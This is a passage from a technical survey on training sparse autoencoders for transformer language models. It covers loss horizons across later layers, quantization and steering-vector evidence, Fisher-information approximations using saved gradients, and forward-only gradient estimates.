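A longer horizon matters when some errors grow much more than others in the later layers. If every error grew by the same factor, the local loss would already rank them correctly. The available measurements give average growth, so they help with choosing $k$ only indirectly.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, made the most relevant measurements. They inserted reconstructions from existing SAEs at eight depths of Llama-3-8B and measured the KL divergence between the original and altered runs $h$ blocks later. They found three patterns:

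- After layers 4 and 8, the divergence grew sharply within one or two blocks and ended above 11 bits at the output.
- After layers 12, 16 and 20, it was lower at first but built up over longer distances.
- After layers 24, 28 and 30, it started low and stayed flat or grew very little.

The SAEs in late layers therefore started with smaller errors, and those errors grew less afterwards. A shorter path to the output can't fully explain their advantage, because the divergences already differed at $h = 0$ and $h = 1$.

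In the running example, the SAE sits after layer 16, which is in the group where much of the divergence appears only after many blocks, so a four-layer horizon could miss it. A short horizon looks safest in the late layers, but it saves little memory there because the full output loss passes through only a few layers anyway. Truncation would save more memory at earlier layers, but it seems harder to justify there.

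However, the size of the growth may not carry over to a well-trained SAE. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept 64 active features per token in SAEs trained with 192, and used texts of only 32 tokens. With the SAE after layer 4, the altered model's most likely token matched the original's in only 0.8% of cases, so the intervention had almost completely broken the model. They also don't explain how they turn an intermediate activation into a probability distribution, and their KL curves may not have the same shape as squared-error curves. In GPT-2 small, the results depended much less on depth.

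Later layers can also reduce an error, so errors don't always grow with distance. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) studied hardware faults that corrupt numbers during a model's computation and found that the early and middle layers often dampened the resulting errors. It attributes this to the activation functions and residual connections. Errors from an SAE may spread differently, because an SAE changes every token's activation systematically, while hardware faults are rare accidents.

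### Experiments with a target a few layers away

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that compares SAEs trained with different horizons on the same model. Braun and colleagues tested only the full set of later layers, together with the KL term. A reader asked whether they had tried using the reconstruction error of just the next layer or the next few. They hadn't explored the setup much, but their informed guess was that such changes could very likely give similar performance.

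The closest evidence comes from quantization. Many methods tune the rounding of one block at a time so that the block's output stays close to the original, which corresponds to $k = 0$. Shabanovi, Golkov and colleagues (2024), in *Interactions Across Blocks in Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models*, instead matched the output up to three blocks later, keeping the later blocks frozen. They rounded the weights to 4 bits and measured average accuracy on 11 tasks. Llama-2-7B improved with $k = 1$ but gained nothing more from $k = 2$ or $k = 3$. Mistral-7B and OPT-6.7B didn't improve, probably in OPT-6.7B's case because tuning with $k = 0$ had already recovered the original accuracy. Another possible reason for the missing gains is that extra nonlinear layers make the loss harder to minimize. Overfitting doesn't seem to be the cause, because more calibration text and fewer tuning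 steps didn't help.

*WKVQuant* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested longer horizons while quantizing weights, keys and values. Its loss uses mean absolute error instead of squared error. The table gives perplexity on three text datasets, with $k$ counted as in this section.

| Horizon $k$ | WikiText2 | Penn Treebank | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.709 | 42.96 | 7.570 |
| 1 | 5.676 | 43.70 | 7.552 |
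| 2 | 5.668 | 46.00 | 7.550 |
| 3 | 5.667 | 41.92 | 7.542 |
| 4 | 5.662 | 39.70 | 7.541 |
| 5 | 5.664 | 40.80 | 7.544 |

The best results came at $k = 4$, but the first extra block gave about 70% of the total gain on WikiText2 and 64% on C4. The results on Penn Treebank first got worse and then better, which suggests that differences of this size are partly noise.

Two other quantization papers also suggest that nearby layers matter. *CBQ* (2023) found that the rounding choices in LLaMA-7B depended on each other most strongly between adjacent layers. *GSQ* (2026) moved the target an even shorter distance, from the output of each weight matrix to the output of its block, and the average score of a 2-bit Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 57.68 to 62.02. But that change meant tuning all the block's matrices together, so the new target may not account for the whole gain.

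These results suggest that the first extra layer or two matter most, but this may not hold for SAEs. In its final form, WKVQuant raised Llama-2-7B's prediction loss on WikiText2 by 0.03 nats, while most of the local SAEs in the GPT-2 comparison raised GPT-2's loss by 0.1 to 0.2 nats. Larger errors can push later layers into a different part of their nonlinear range. Accuracy and perplexity also can't show whether an SAE has learned the same features.

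### Source and target layers in steering

Work on steering vectors uses a similar objective with the sign reversed. A steering vector is a fixed vector that an experimenter adds to the residual stream to change a model's behavior. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, trained such vectors without specifying the behavior in advance. Their method adds a vector $\theta$ at a source layer, such as layer 6, and looks for the largest change at a target layer, such as layer 10. In its simplest form, the objective is

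$$\max_{\lVert \theta \rVert = r} \; \sum_t \lVert x_{\text{target},t}(\theta) - x_{\text{target},t}(0) \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $t$ runs over tokens and $r$ fixes the vector's length. The gradient passes only through the layers between source and target, so the activation memory is the same as for a truncated loss with $k = 4$.

The learned vectors often changed the model's text in a coherent way. Random vectors of the same length usually led the model to rephrase its original answer, if they changed anything. A large effect a few layers later therefore seems a useful sign that a direction matters to the model's behavior. But a direction with a small effect at layer 10 may still matter at layer 20, and an SAE trained with a short horizon would give it too little weight.

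A follow-up, *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, replaces most of this training with a calculation on the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives between two layers. Its vectors are the leading singular vectors of this matrix, which are the directions that the layers in between amplify most. When errors are small, the truncated loss also penalizes them most heavily along these directions. The calculation takes little enough compute to run for every pair of source and target layers. An SAE researcher could use the results to see how the most amplified directions change as the target layer moves. If they hardly change beyond some layer, extending the loss past that layer probably adds little.

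### Choosing the horizon

A small test on the actual model is probably a better guide than results from other models. The researcher can insert an existing local SAE, run a few hundred thousand tokens through the model, and record each token's squared error at every later layer along with the KL divergence at the output. The test needs little memory because it has no backward pass. A sensible choice is the smallest $k$ at which the squared error predicts the KL divergence about as well as at larger $k$. An error at one token can change the predictions at later ones, so it may help to compare totals for whole texts as well.

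Computation sets the other limit. In the Llama example, each additional layer takes 1 GB and adds about 14% of a local step's multiplications.

Any comparison of horizons should keep the number of active features the same. The size of the squared error changes with $k$, so the same sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ gives a sparser SAE at one horizon than at another. SAEs that keep a fixed number of features per token avoid this problem.

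### Weighting layers and tokens

If the loss adds up errors from several layers, the later ones can dominate simply because their activations are larger. *The Devil Is in the Reconstruction Loss Scale* (2026) measured the average size of block outputs in several model families and found that it varies widely and generally grows with depth. If activations double in length between two layers, the same relative error counts four times as much at the second. Dividing each layer's error by the variance of the original activations there corrects for this:

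$$w_j = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\, \lVert x_{l+j} - \mathbb{E}\,x_{l+j} \rVert_2^2} .$$

The researcher can compute these weights once before training, so the loss still works with micro-batches.

Braun and colleagues divided the later-layer term's total coefficient evenly among the layers, without normalizing them in this way. The total was 2.5 for SAEs before layers 2 and 6 and 0.05 for SAEs before layer 10. They explored few alternatives and expected other weights to work better. The fifty-fold difference between these totals within one small model suggests that an unnormalized coefficient won't transfer to another model without new tuning.

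Some tokens need separate treatment. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports that the first token of a text, and sometimes one other token, can have an activation 10 to 100 times as long as any other token's. In layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the SAE's squared error. A 1% error in an activation 100 times the usual length adds as much squared error as losing an ordinary token's activation completely.

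The simplest remedy is to leave such tokens out of both the loss and the variance. Because the SAE is then barely trained to reconstruct them, the program should also pass their original activations through unchanged. Otherwise, later tokens that attend to them would receive faulty information.

Other remedies change the error measure for all tokens. Yue and colleagues use the absolute error, which gives one error of 10 the same weight as ten errors of 1, while the squared error gives it ten times as much. *CBQ* adds a KL divergence between the activations, after applying a softmax to their entries. This may be a poor choice for an SAE, because one very large entry would take nearly all the probability and hide errors in the rest. Normalizing each activation before the comparison removes differences in length, but the loss then doesn't penalize reconstructions for being too short.

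### Checking a run at the output

A truncated loss can keep falling while the model's predictions stop improving, so a run needs occasional checks at the output. Every thousand steps or so, the program can insert the SAE, run some held-out text through the whole model in no-grad mode, and compute the KL divergence in chunks. The check takes little memory beyond the later layers' weights. If those weights are in CPU memory, copying all 6.3 GB to the GPU at 25 GB per second takes about a quarter of a second. In the Llama example with $k = 4$, one check on 8,192 tokens takes about as many multiplications as 1.6 training steps, so checking every thousand steps adds less than 0.2% to the run's computation.

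*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives two reasons to choose the output measure carefully. First, SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active improved on earlier designs by more in prediction loss than in squared error, so one can't infer prediction loss from squared error. Second, a common score measures how much of the damage caused by zeroing the activation is avoided by using the SAE's reconstruction instead. The SAE that reduced GPT-4 to the level of a model with 10% of its training compute still scored 98.2%, because zeroing the activation is so destructive that almost any reconstruction scores well. The KL divergence or the increase in prediction loss is more informative.

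The most useful baseline is a local SAE with the same number of active features and the same training text. If the truncated loss gives no lower KL divergence than this baseline, the extra layers aren't worth the time and memory they take. If training with the truncated loss starts well and then stalls, the researcher can lengthen the horizon or finish with a short output-loss phase, which has a higher peak memory.

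## Stored gradients and forward-only estimates

A researcher can also keep information about the output in the loss without backpropagating through the downstream layers at every step. One way is to run that backward pass once on each text before SAE training starts and save the gradients. Another is to estimate gradients from forward passes alone, which don't require storing activations.

### From reconstruction error to output change

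Saved gradients are useful because of the quadratic approximation from the first section. Let $y$ be the original probabilities at one position, and let $\Delta z_v$ be the change that the reconstruction error $\delta$ causes in the logit of token $v$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(y, \hat y) = \log \sum_v y_v e^{\Delta z_v} - \sum_v y_v \Delta z_v .$$

For small changes, the first term is approximately the mean of $\Delta z$ plus half its variance. The second term cancels the mean, which leaves

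$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}_y(\Delta z) .$$

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) derives the same expression for steering vectors. The divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y)$, has the same leading term. To first order, $\Delta z$ is a linear function of $\delta$, so its variance is a quadratic one:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\, \delta^\top M \delta, \qquad M = J^\top F J .$$

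$J$ is the downstream derivatives and $F$ is the output sensitivity, both from the first section. $F$ is usually called the Fisher information, and $M$ is the same information carried back to layer $l$.

There is no first-order term because the KL divergence is zero at $\delta = 0$ and never negative, so its slope there is zero. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) points out that the zero slope also makes $M$ the exact second derivative at that point. The curvature of the later layers would normally add another term, but that term is multiplied by the slope and so vanishes.

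The next-token prediction loss does have a first-order term. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) found in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* that this term dominated the change in prediction loss after small perturbations, while the quadratic form predicted the change in KL divergence. An SAE trained on the first-order term would learn to improve the model's predictions instead of reproducing them.

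### Estimating $M$ from sampled tokens

At width 4,096, $M$ has 16.8 million entries for every token of text, far too many to save. A single gradient vector per token can stand in for it:

1. The program runs the original model on a text and, at each position, draws a token $v$ from the model's own probabilities.
2. It adds up the log-probabilities of the drawn tokens and backpropagates the sum to layer $l$.
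3. It saves the gradient $g$ at each token, along with the activation.

For a prediction at one position, the error changes $\log y_v$ by $\Delta z_v$ minus an amount that is the same for every token, so the two have the same variance. To first order the change in $\log y_v$ is $g \cdot \delta$, which averages to zero over the draws. Therefore

$$\delta^\top M \delta = \mathbb{E}_v\big[(g \cdot \delta)^2\big], \qquad M = \mathbb{E}_v\big[g g^\top\big] .$$

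The second identity appears in *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025). The identity also holds when one backward pass covers a whole text. The draws at different positions are independent and each contribution averages to zero, so the products of contributions from different positions average to zero.

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the error raises the first token's logit by 0.1. The variance is $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.0016$, and the approximation is half of that, 0.0008 nats. The exact value is 0.00078. With one sampled gradient, the estimate is 0.0002 if the program draws the first token and 0.0032 if it draws the second. The average, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, is 0.0008.

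The SAE can then train on

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, (g \cdot \delta)^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 ,$$

where $z$ again stands for the SAE's features and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the output term. The squared error is still useful because each $g$ covers only one direction of one activation.

Each gradient takes 8 KB in 16-bit precision, as much as the activation. For 100 million tokens, the two together take 1.6 TB of disk space. The language model doesn't have to be in memory during SAE training, so the Llama-3.1-8B example needs about 10 GB of memory, compared with 44 GB for an output-loss step with a chunked loss.

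Collecting the gradients still requires storing activations in every downstream layer. But the collection run doesn't keep an SAE or optimizer in memory, and it can process one text at a time, with checkpointing, without changing the result. For an SAE in the middle of the model, collection takes as much computation per token as 1.5 forward passes, compared with 2 for an output-loss step. The difference is larger for six SAEs at the same layer, because they can all use the same saved gradients, while training them with an output loss takes 7 forward passes. One backward pass also produces gradients at every layer it crosses, so SAEs at several depths can use its results.

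### Errors too large for the approximation

In the two-token example, suppose the error changes the first logit by 3 instead of 0.1. The approximation gives 0.72 nats whether the logit rises or falls. The exact divergence is 0.39 nats if it rises and 0.97 if it falls, so the approximation can be too high or too low.

The prediction works well for small changes in real models. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared predicted and measured KL divergence in 99 tests on 11 models. The measured value was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the prediction, with a median of 1.00. Picozzi also switched off single SAE features in Pythia-410M 303 times. Ranking these interventions by predicted effect gave a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured effects, compared with 0.896 for ranking by feature activity.

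An SAE's total reconstruction error combines many missing and distorted features, so it can be much larger than the change from removing a single feature. Models may also have plateaus, regions around an activation where small changes hardly affect the output but larger ones do. A gradient measured on a plateau would greatly underestimate the harm from a large error.

The approximation may be useful for comparing directions even when its values are inaccurate. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used $M$ to find steering directions that change a chosen concept while disturbing the output as little as possible. In small synthetic models, these directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.997 with the exact best ones, even at steps typically 82 to 1,183 times larger than those for which the paper's theory guarantees an accurate KL value. It's unclear whether this holds for SAE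 errors in a trained transformer.

A researcher can test an existing SAE with forward passes alone by inserting $x_l + t\delta$ for $t = 0.5$ and $t = 1$. If the quadratic form holds, the KL divergence at $t = 1$ is four times the divergence at $t = 0.5$.

### Interactions between tokens

Attention combines information from several tokens, so errors at different tokens can add up or cancel. Mudarisov and colleagues therefore define $M$ for all the tokens of a text together. Training on shuffled tokens uses only the blocks of this larger matrix that describe individual tokens.

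Suppose a later layer uses only the sum of one number from each of two tokens, and the output's sensitivity to this sum is 1. Errors of 0.1 at both tokens have an effect of $\tfrac12 (0.2)^2 = 0.02$ nats, while errors of 0.1 and −0.1 cancel and have no effect. The shuffled loss is 0.01 nats in both cases. The gap between the shuffled loss and the actual effect grows with the number of tokens if their errors point the same way, as they might when an SAE gives every reconstruction too small a norm.

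Keeping the texts whole solves this in principle. If $s$ runs over the tokens of a text,

$$\delta^\top M \delta = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_s g_s \cdot \delta_s\Big)^2\Big] ,$$

and the saved gradients are the same ones as before. But each text then gives a single squared number instead of one per token, so the estimate is much noisier.

### Noise in one sampled gradient

The noise is worst when the model assigns nearly all the probability to one token. If one of two tokens has probability 0.99, the estimate is about 1% of the correct value in 99% of draws and 99 times the correct value in the rest. Training averages over many tokens, but rare, very large terms can still make it unstable. Saving several gradients per token reduces the noise, but each one requires another backward pass and another 8 KB.

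A few well-chosen directions per token might be enough. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, Wang and colleagues found that $M$ had an effective rank of about 3 to 6 out of 4,096, measured within the 50 leading directions they computed. Saving five directions would take 41 KB per token, or 4.1 TB for 100 million tokens. Finding them is a bigger obstacle than storing them, because the method multiplies $M$ by 140 vectors for each activation, and each product takes two forward passes and one backward pass through the later layers. The low ranks may be partly due to the choice of text, because the experiments used only positions where the model's three most likely next tokens were verb forms with a combined probability of at least 0.7.

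Mudarisov and colleagues used a quadratic penalty of this kind to train compressed language models rather than SAEs. They added it to each of three output losses and compared 14 pairs of runs per loss. With $\mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y)$, the penalty improved perplexity in 9 pairs, by 21 points on average. With a modified KL loss, it helped in 10 pairs, by 59 points on average. With $\mathrm{KL}(y, \hat y)$, it helped in 8 pairs, but average perplexity got worse by 38 points. They always added the penalty to an output loss, so these results don't show that it can replace one.

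### Choosing features by their gradients

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, use gradients to choose which features are active, while the training loss remains the squared reconstruction error. Their gradient SAE keeps the $K$ features with the highest scores

$$z_i \big(1 + \beta\, |w_i \cdot g| \big) ,$$

where $z_i$ is the feature's value before selection, $w_i$ is its decoder direction, and $g$ is the gradient of the next-token prediction loss. The product $z_i |w_i \cdot g|$ estimates how much removing the feature would change that loss. With $\beta = 100{,}000$, a feature with value 1.5 and $|w_i \cdot g| = 0.00001$ scores 3, and beats a feature with value 2 that has no estimated effect.

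On GPT-2 small, the gradient SAEs had about the same squared error as ordinary SAEs with the same number of active features, and raised the model's prediction loss slightly less. With 32 active features per token, 34% of the gradient SAEs' features were never active over five consecutive batches, compared with 43% for ordinary SAEs and 29% for end-to-end SAEs. Adding a gradient SAE feature's direction to the model's activations raised the probability of the tokens associated with that feature more than five times as much as with ordinary SAEs. Human raters found the features of gradient and ordinary SAEs about equally interpretable.

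Computing the gradient takes a backward pass through the later layers, both during training and when applying the finished SAE to new text. Olmo and colleagues report that this added little overhead when they trained on GPT-2 models. The gradient doesn't depend on the SAE, so a program could compute it in advance for the training text, but new text would still need a backward pass. A more basic problem is that the prediction loss depends on the actual next token, so the same activation can have different active features depending on a token the model hasn't processed yet. This makes it harder to treat the features as a description of the model's internal state.

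### Decoder-Preserving SAEs

Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, adds a loss that needs neither gradients from the output nor the downstream layers. It preserves the information that a linear readout can recover from the activations. Let $X$ hold the activations of $n$ tokens, one per row, and let $t$ hold one number per token, such as whether the token is part of a name. Ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large weights, predicts $t$ as

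$$K_X\, t, \qquad K_X = X (X^\top X + n\rho I)^{-1} X^\top ,$$

where $\rho$ is the strength of the penalty. The extra loss compares these predictions with those of a second regression, fitted to the reconstructions $\hat X$, over many random targets $t$.

This limits the influence of high-variance directions. If the penalty term $n\rho$ equals 1, losing a direction with a total squared size of 100 adds 0.98 to the loss, and losing one with a total squared size of 1 adds 0.25. Squared error would add 100 and 1. However, the loss doesn't measure which directions the later layers use. If all the activations are rotated in the same way, the loss stays at zero because a new regression can undo the rotation, but the frozen layers can't undo it. Deshpande therefore keeps the squared error as well, and states that the loss isn't a Fisher-information metric.

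Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs after block 8 of GPT-2 small, with and without the extra loss. The extra loss reduced the readout error by 10.6–11.4% and left the squared error almost unchanged. The table shows the results of replacing the original activations with the reconstructions. In the indirect-object task, described earlier, GPT-2 has to name the person who receives an object.

| Pair | Output KL on ordinary text, relative to the ordinary SAE | Change in accuracy on the indirect-object task |
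|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | −2.4 percentage points |
| 2 | 0.97 | −0.9 percentage points |
| 3 | 0.98 | −1.5 percentage points |

The KL divergence fell by only 1–3%, and accuracy got worse in every pair. The loss adds little overhead (21% to the time for the SAE's own training step and about 6 MiB of memory), but it is a poor substitute for an output loss. Karvonen's short phase of training on an output loss closed 20–50% of the loss gap, a related measure.

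### Forward-mode derivatives

Forward-mode differentiation computes derivatives in the same order as the model computes its activations. The researcher chooses a direction in which to change the trained weights, and each operation passes on its output together with the output's rate of change along that direction:

$$y = f(x), \qquad \dot y = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\, \dot x .$$

Forward-mode differentiation uses each activation function's slope immediately and then discards it, so it doesn't need to store slopes for a backward pass. In *Randomized Forward Mode of Automatic Differentiation For Optimization Algorithms* (2023), peak memory with forward mode stayed constant as the computation got longer. It grew in proportion to length with ordinary backpropagation, and in proportion to the square root of length with checkpointing.

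Forward mode gives a single number, the slope of the loss along the chosen direction. For a frozen linear map, it computes $Wx$ and $W\dot x$, so one direction takes about as much computation as two forward passes. Ordinary backpropagation through frozen layers takes about the same amount and gives the gradient for every trained weight. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) measured running times of 3–4 times the forward pass for forward mode and 4–5 times for backpropagation. However, all the weights in those networks were trainable, so forward mode needed a third product for each matrix.

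Wang and colleagues found that forward mode conflicted with the fused attention and normalization kernels in 8B models. Instead, they ran the later layers twice, with small shifts in opposite directions, and divided the difference in the results by the distance between the shifts. In BF16, rounding can erase such small shifts.

### Zeroth-order estimates and the number of weights

Zeroth-order methods apply the same idea to the loss itself. For weights $\theta$, a random direction $v$ and a small step $\epsilon$, they estimate the gradient as

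$$\hat g = \frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta + \epsilon v) - \mathcal{L}(\theta - \epsilon v)}{2\epsilon}\, v .$$

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes MeZO, which uses forward-only gradient estimates to fine-tune a language model with the same memory as running it. MeZO needed up to 12 times less memory than backpropagation and reached comparable results on many tasks.

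With random directions, both forward mode and zeroth-order methods give the right gradient on average, apart from a small error due to the step size. But averaging over $m$ directions leaves an error of roughly $\sqrt{P/m}$ times the gradient's length, where $P$ is the number of trained weights. For the SAE in the Llama example, with 537 million weights, 1,000 directions would leave an error about 730 times as large as the gradient. Perturbing the SAE's output and backpropagating only through the SAE doesn't help enough, because the output still has 34 million numbers (8,192 tokens of width 4,096).

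Computing an exact gradient in forward mode requires one direction per weight. The table gives estimates of how long this would take on an A100 for the 16 layers after the SAE, with 8,192 tokens and 27 milliseconds per layer for the forward pass. All the directions share one calculation of the ordinary activations.

| Trained component | Weights | Time for one exact gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector made from 8 fixed directions | 8 | 4 seconds |
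| Unrestricted steering vector | 4,096 | 30 minutes |
| Rank-2 adapter on the SAE | 278,528 | 33 hours |
| Whole SAE | 537 million | 7 years |

Checkpointed backpropagation would take about 1.3 seconds in every case and store about 2.1 GB. Forward mode therefore makes sense only for a few weights, and mainly when even the checkpoints don't fit in memory.

Malladi and colleagues attribute MeZO's success on models with billions of weights largely to adequate pretraining, which an SAE with random starting weights doesn't have. An SAE trained on a local loss is a more promising starting point, but *FZOO* (2025) reports that MeZO usually needs tens of times more steps than ordinary optimizers. Even 20 times as many steps would lengthen Karvonen's output-loss phase from 25 million tokens to 500 million, the length of the whole original run. FZOO's own method needs about a third as many forward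 passes as MeZO on average, but that would still be several times more than the short phase needs with backpropagation.

For a steering vector made from 8 fixed directions, 16 forward passes are enough to measure the slope along each direction without random sampling. Zeroth-order methods can also optimize measures that have no useful gradient, such as the share of answers in which the model shows the intended behavior.
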